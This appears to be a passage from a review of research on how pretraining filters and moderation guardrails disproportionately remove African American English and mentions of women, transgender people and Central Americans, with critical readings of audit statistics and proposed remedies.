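*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found a related problem in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. In its opening example, a tweet begins "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five of the six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole dataset, all six gave standard continuations lower perplexity, even after AAE text. Results were more mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 picked the standard one 59.9 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no preference, and Gemma 3 picked AAE 63.4 percent of the time. Gemma's preference for AAE may not be robust, because it picked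 AAE only 42.9 percent of the time on a separate set of test tweets.

The perplexity result probably overstates the bias. The AAE texts were real tweets, but Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions, and language models tend to predict machine-written text more easily. Like Yang's study, the experiment does not link the preference to filtering.

Filtering probably explains only a minority of the shortage of AAE. Even without its blocklist, C4 is only about 0.11 percent AAE, while AAE speakers make up nearly a tenth of the US population. This comparison exaggerates the shortage, since many AAE speakers write web pages in standard English. But removing the blocklist would make the AAE share only about 1.6 times as large, so most of the shortage must come from which text is on the web, which sites developers use and what their other filters remove. Deas and colleagues also suspect that sources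 matter more than filters, because transcripts of natural AAE conversation are rare online. GPT-2 was already much worse at AAE before Xu and colleagues detoxified it, even though OpenAI had used Reddit links to choose its training data, not a toxicity classifier.

Several filters in a row could still add up to a large effect. A direct test would train two models on C4, one with the blocklist applied and one without, and compare them on AAE. Longpre and colleagues trained such a pair but tested them on question answering and toxicity, not dialect.

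### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to stop using blocklists, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. Their public version of C4 without the list has about 166,000 more pages labeled AAE, but it also restores a lot of pornography that the list had removed. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the list reduced toxic generation by about a quarter, so a developer who drops it would probably want a more precise filter in its place.

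Better labels would help classifiers. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators labeled less text as offensive when they were told about dialect, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this information can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. The survey describes an automated alternative, in which researchers used GPT-3 to convert AAE tweets into white-aligned English and so correct the tweets' labels. Referring to the same research, Xu and colleagues call the best methods for removing bias "still far from perfect".

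Developers can also train a classifier not to rely on signs of AAE. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) did this with adversarial training, in which a second component penalizes the classifier for using those signs as it learns to detect abuse. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAE and had little effect on the detection of hate speech. They tested the method on tweets, so it might work less well on long web pages.

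Another option is a more lenient threshold for AAE. In a hypothetical example, a corpus has 10,000 AAE pages, of which 500 are abusive. The usual threshold removes 400 abusive pages and 3,800 harmless ones, while a higher threshold removes 250 abusive pages and 570 harmless ones. The higher threshold keeps 3,230 more harmless pages and 150 more abusive ones, which looks like a good tradeoff for pretraining.

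Sabadin and colleagues object that lowering a system's sensitivity to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers. This objection is strong for a social network, where people would receive the abuse that the filter missed. It matters less for a corpus, though a model could learn to imitate the abuse. A more practical difficulty is identifying which pages are in AAE. With the current detector, more than half of the pages treated leniently would not be in AAE.

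Audits can at least reveal the problem before training. Deas and colleagues could examine Dolma because its developers had published both the corpus and the toxicity filter. They found that the filter gave AAE lower scores, but that Dolma had a larger AAE share than most of the other corpora, which an audit of the filter alone would have missed. Sabadin and colleagues add that audits should report missed abuse as well as false alarms, because a system that handles a language poorly may flag very little in it and so look fair.

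Developers can also correct a finished model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used steering to make continuations match the dialect of the prompt. After AAE prompts, steering raised the share of choices that matched the dialect by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which model had been steered, and preferred the steered model's dialect 73.0 percent of the time and the original's 9.8 percent. However, Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred a chatbot that wrote in standard English, and they argue that a model should understand AAE whether or not it writes it.

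Collecting text from AAE speakers would address the shortage directly, but existing collections are tiny. The interview transcripts that Deas and colleagues took from the Corpus of Regional African American Language contain roughly 700,000 words. Raising AAE to 1 percent of C4's tokens would take about 2,000 times that amount. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more text without speakers' consent could expose private information and add to the misrepresentation. They recommend involving AAE speakers in choosing the sources, especially for medical and legal systems, where misunderstandings can do the most harm.

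## Whose mentions filters remove: two audits of web text

A filter can remove text by a group of people or text about them, and these are often different pages. For example, a transgender woman may write a blog about growing tomatoes, while a news report about a law restricting transgender athletes could be by anybody. Welbl and colleagues argue that handling both kinds of text is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be fair. The research on African American English mostly concerns text by a group. If a filter removes text about a group, the model has less to draw on when answering questions about those people.

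Text about a group is easier to find because it usually contains a person's name or a word for the group. Marco Antonio Stranisci, of the University of Turin, led two audits that used these to measure whose mentions filters remove.

### Famous names in Common Crawl

For the first audit, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used software to find people's names and matched these through Wikipedia to a database of 10.8 million people. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a label that also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They ran two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters on the text around the names.

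| Percent of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
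| Quality filter, WebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |
| Average mentions per sample | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. C4's blocklist and two of the classifiers clearly remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The difference is not clear for the Perspective API, which removed about 29 mentions of Western women per sample and would have removed 24 at the men's rate.

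The quality filters removed far more mentions, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. Women make up 21.5 percent of mentions in an unfiltered sample. At the rates in the table, C4's blocklist would lower their share to 21.2 percent, while the WebText quality filter would raise it to 24.7 percent. A developer who used both could easily end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the raw crawl.

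These rows aren't fully comparable, because the word lists and toxicity classifiers worked on one sentence at a time and the quality filters worked on whole pages. The blocklist figures therefore understate the list's effect in C4, where it removed whole pages.

Part of the gender gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. The men whose mentions the filters removed had much the same jobs as men in general. A developer who deletes pornography will almost inevitably delete the names of its performers too, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this isn't necessarily bad.

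Some other removals look like mistakes. The blocklist's most frequent matches included "dick", which was presumably sometimes a person's name, since every sentence named a person. HateBase's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it probably removed some historical writing and wedding news.

The audit covers only people with an entry in the database, which has more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. A local newspaper's story about a female nurse with no entry would not count as a mention of a woman.

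### Whose websites the quality filters drop

Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain why quality filters removed more mentions of men. They rule out harm detection, since the WebText filter kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as toxic. Subject matter is a more likely explanation, since *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that some quality filters behave much like filters for particular topics.

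The researchers studied text by people rather than text about them. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves or their organization. From these pages they worked out each site's subject and location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then ran six quality filters and four English-language detectors on another page from the same site. For most filters, they examined the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, so a group that scored no better or worse than average would lose 10 percent of its pages.

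A quality filter modeled on GPT-3's put 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of realtors' pages in the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. News sites scored highest. A filter trained only on Wikipedia favored pages about research, film and music. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

In the first audit, the Western women were most often actors and singers, while the Western men were most often writers and politicians. The Wikipedia filter may have kept more mentions of women because it favored film and music. This is only a guess, and it fits the WebText filter less well, because the similar filter that Lucy and colleagues tested favored news, books and software.

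A filter can also treat text about women differently from text by women. It could, for example, keep pages about famous actresses and drop pages by mothers. The Wikipedia filter put about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma" in the bottom tenth, twice the average. Lucy and colleagues didn't study race or gender, because few people state either on these pages. Two words are also weak evidence about women in general.

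The English-language detectors did worst on pages from Asia, even after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for subject. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the software misclassified English text full of local names as a foreign language. The true losses are probably larger, because the study included only pages that another detector had rated more likely than not to be English.

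### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

The second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), went beyond famous names by also searching about 103,000 pages from the same snapshot for words that describe gender identity or nationality. It compared four pretraining filters: C4's blocklist, HateBase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier built from posts in banned Reddit communities. It also ran three guardrails on the same sentences: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from a research benchmark.

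They used Cohen's kappa to measure how far two systems agreed. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two systems that each flag 10 percent of sentences at random will agree on 82 percent of them, mostly because neither flags the sentence. If two systems flag at that rate and agree on 91 percent, their kappa is only 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100.

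| Kappa with | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | – | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more with a list of rude words than with Llama Guard. One reason is that Meta's policy for Llama Guard emphasizes privacy and intellectual property. The test may also have added noise, since it gave the guardrails each web sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot.

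Stranisci and colleagues also ran the three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. The number labeled unsafe ranged from 3,921 to 10,800, depending on the guardrail. Two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, and three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and harmful depictions of people. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were nonviolent crime, sensitive politics and sexual content. The researchers take these results as evidence that filters miss a lot of harmful content.

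None of the four filters is built to find private information. But nobody checked most of the guardrails' labels, and Meta warns that Llama Guard may lack the information needed to assess intellectual property. The same paper reports that people would keep nine-tenths of what the guardrails flag. If the guardrails are wrong that often, their labels are poor evidence of what the filters missed.

### Transgender, female and Central American mentions

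The audit's main result is that several systems flagged some groups much more often than others.

| Percent flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
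| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues call this "epistemic erasure" and argue that it happens twice, first when filters clean the corpus and again when guardrails check a chatbot's answers. The table doesn't establish this, because they calculated the rates only on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. In the first audit, the same blocklist removed 1.6 to 4.2 percent of mentions, far less than half.

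A group can have a higher rate in this table and still lose a smaller share of its mentions. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention cisgender people and another 10,000 mention transgender people, and at least one filter flags 400 of the first and 200 of the second. At the rates in the table, the blocklist would remove 194 of the 400 and 154 of the 200, which is 1.9 percent of all the sentences mentioning cisgender people and 1.5 percent of those mentioning transgender people. The reverse could just as well be true, because the table's rates don't show what share of each group's mentions is removed.

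The four filters' rates for any group should also total at least 100 percent if every sentence has at least one flag, but for cisgender mentions they total 77.3 percent. More than a fifth of those sentences apparently had no flag, and the paper doesn't explain why. Excluding the unflagged sentences would raise the blocklist's rate for cisgender mentions to at least 63 percent. If every sentence that mentions transgender people did have a flag, this would close about half of the gap between the blocklist's rates for the two groups.

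The Central American figures are so extreme that they probably reflect the kinds of sites where the words appear. The audit used a United Nations list of regions that counts Mexico as part of Central America, and pornographic sites often use nationalities as search categories. That would explain why a list of mostly sexual words flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences and a list of slurs flagged 0.2 percent. News reports from Guatemala would mostly have passed all four filters and so never entered the calculation. The same problem could account for some of the gaps for women and transgender people. Sorting the sentences by subject would have helped test this.

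### What two annotators would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students could explain what harm might come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of those that guardrails had flagged. The team then sorted the students' explanations by subject.

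| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted | 17 | Expresses a political view | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behavior | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

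Some of the students' reasons for keeping text are convincing. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one student pointed out that removing it would lose health information. Other reasons are harder to accept. The students wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but they wanted to remove a similar sentence about webcam performers. The web has many such advertisements, so deleting one would barely affect how well sex workers are represented.

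The team deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5 percent doesn't apply to filtered web text in general. Sentences that almost any system would flag, such as explicit pornography, were probably scarce in the sample. When Dodge and colleagues read pages that C4's blocklist had removed, they judged most of them offensive or sexual.

The sample seems to have been unusual in that a flag barely predicted which sentences the students would remove. The students agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If both removed sentences at the same rate, each must have removed about one in six. They would then have kept about 83 percent of the whole sample, no more than they kept of the flagged sentences. This calculation is rough, and the exact comparison depends on how the team combined the two students' answers.

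Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass and say that two people can't capture how judgments of harm vary between cultures. They also don't report the students' answers separately for each identity group, so the annotation can't show that the systems make more mistakes about transgender people than about cisgender people.

### Testing only acceptable text

A better way to look for such mistakes is to start with text that nobody should remove. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, did this with five moderation services, including the Perspective API and Llama Guard. Their texts included online comments that raters had labeled harmless, and plot summaries of films and television episodes with age ratings suitable for 13-year-olds. For each of nine identity groups, they calculated:

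suppression = share of acceptable texts about the group that a service flags / share of all acceptable texts that it flags

If a service wrongly flags 4 percent of all acceptable texts and 6 percent of those about disabled people, the ratio is 1.5. Overall, the ratio was above 1 for every group except straight people and Christians, or seven of the nine. The seven included men and white people as well as women, non-white people and LGBT people, so part of the problem seems to be that mentioning identity at all makes a flag more likely. The services tended to flag text about disability for self-harm and text about non-Christian religions for hate.

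This is much better evidence of wrongful flagging than the rates in the second audit. It has its own weaknesses, such as counting a film as related to women if two named women in it talk to each other about something other than a man. Also, of the five moderation services it tested, only the Perspective API is well known as a pretraining filter.

Another way to rule out differences in subject is to change only the group in a sentence. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, built by recombining the same elements. The systems rated identical sentences very differently, especially for some groups. This supports the second audit's finding that the choice of guardrail matters, and pornography can't explain these differences.

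Guardrails also miss harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four of them on about 1,200 texts, roughly half of them already labeled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful texts, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. All four flagged harmless texts less often than six general-purpose models did on average. Hu doesn't break the errors down by group, but gives examples of both kinds from the general-purpose models. Two of those models flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Another passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools."

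### The missing trained models

None of these audits involved training a model on the filtered text. Stranisci and colleagues suggest that removing mentions of Central Americans could lead to the geographical biases that other researchers have found in language models, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Welbl and colleagues, who found that models trained on filtered text were worse at predicting text, especially about women and Hispanic Americans. But their mildest filter removed 15 percent of C4, while Stranisci and Hardmeier used the same classifier with a much higher threshold and removed about 0.1 percent of mentions.

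A model would probably learn almost as much about famous women from 96 percent of their mentions as from all of them. The loss could matter more for groups that web pages rarely mention. The effect also depends on which mentions the filter removes. Removing mostly pornography may leave text that describes women more fairly, and removing toxic sentences did reduce stereotyping in Trhlik and colleagues' small models. But if a filter removes coming-out stories and keeps politely worded hostility, the model will learn a worse picture of gay people, even though the corpus looks cleaner.
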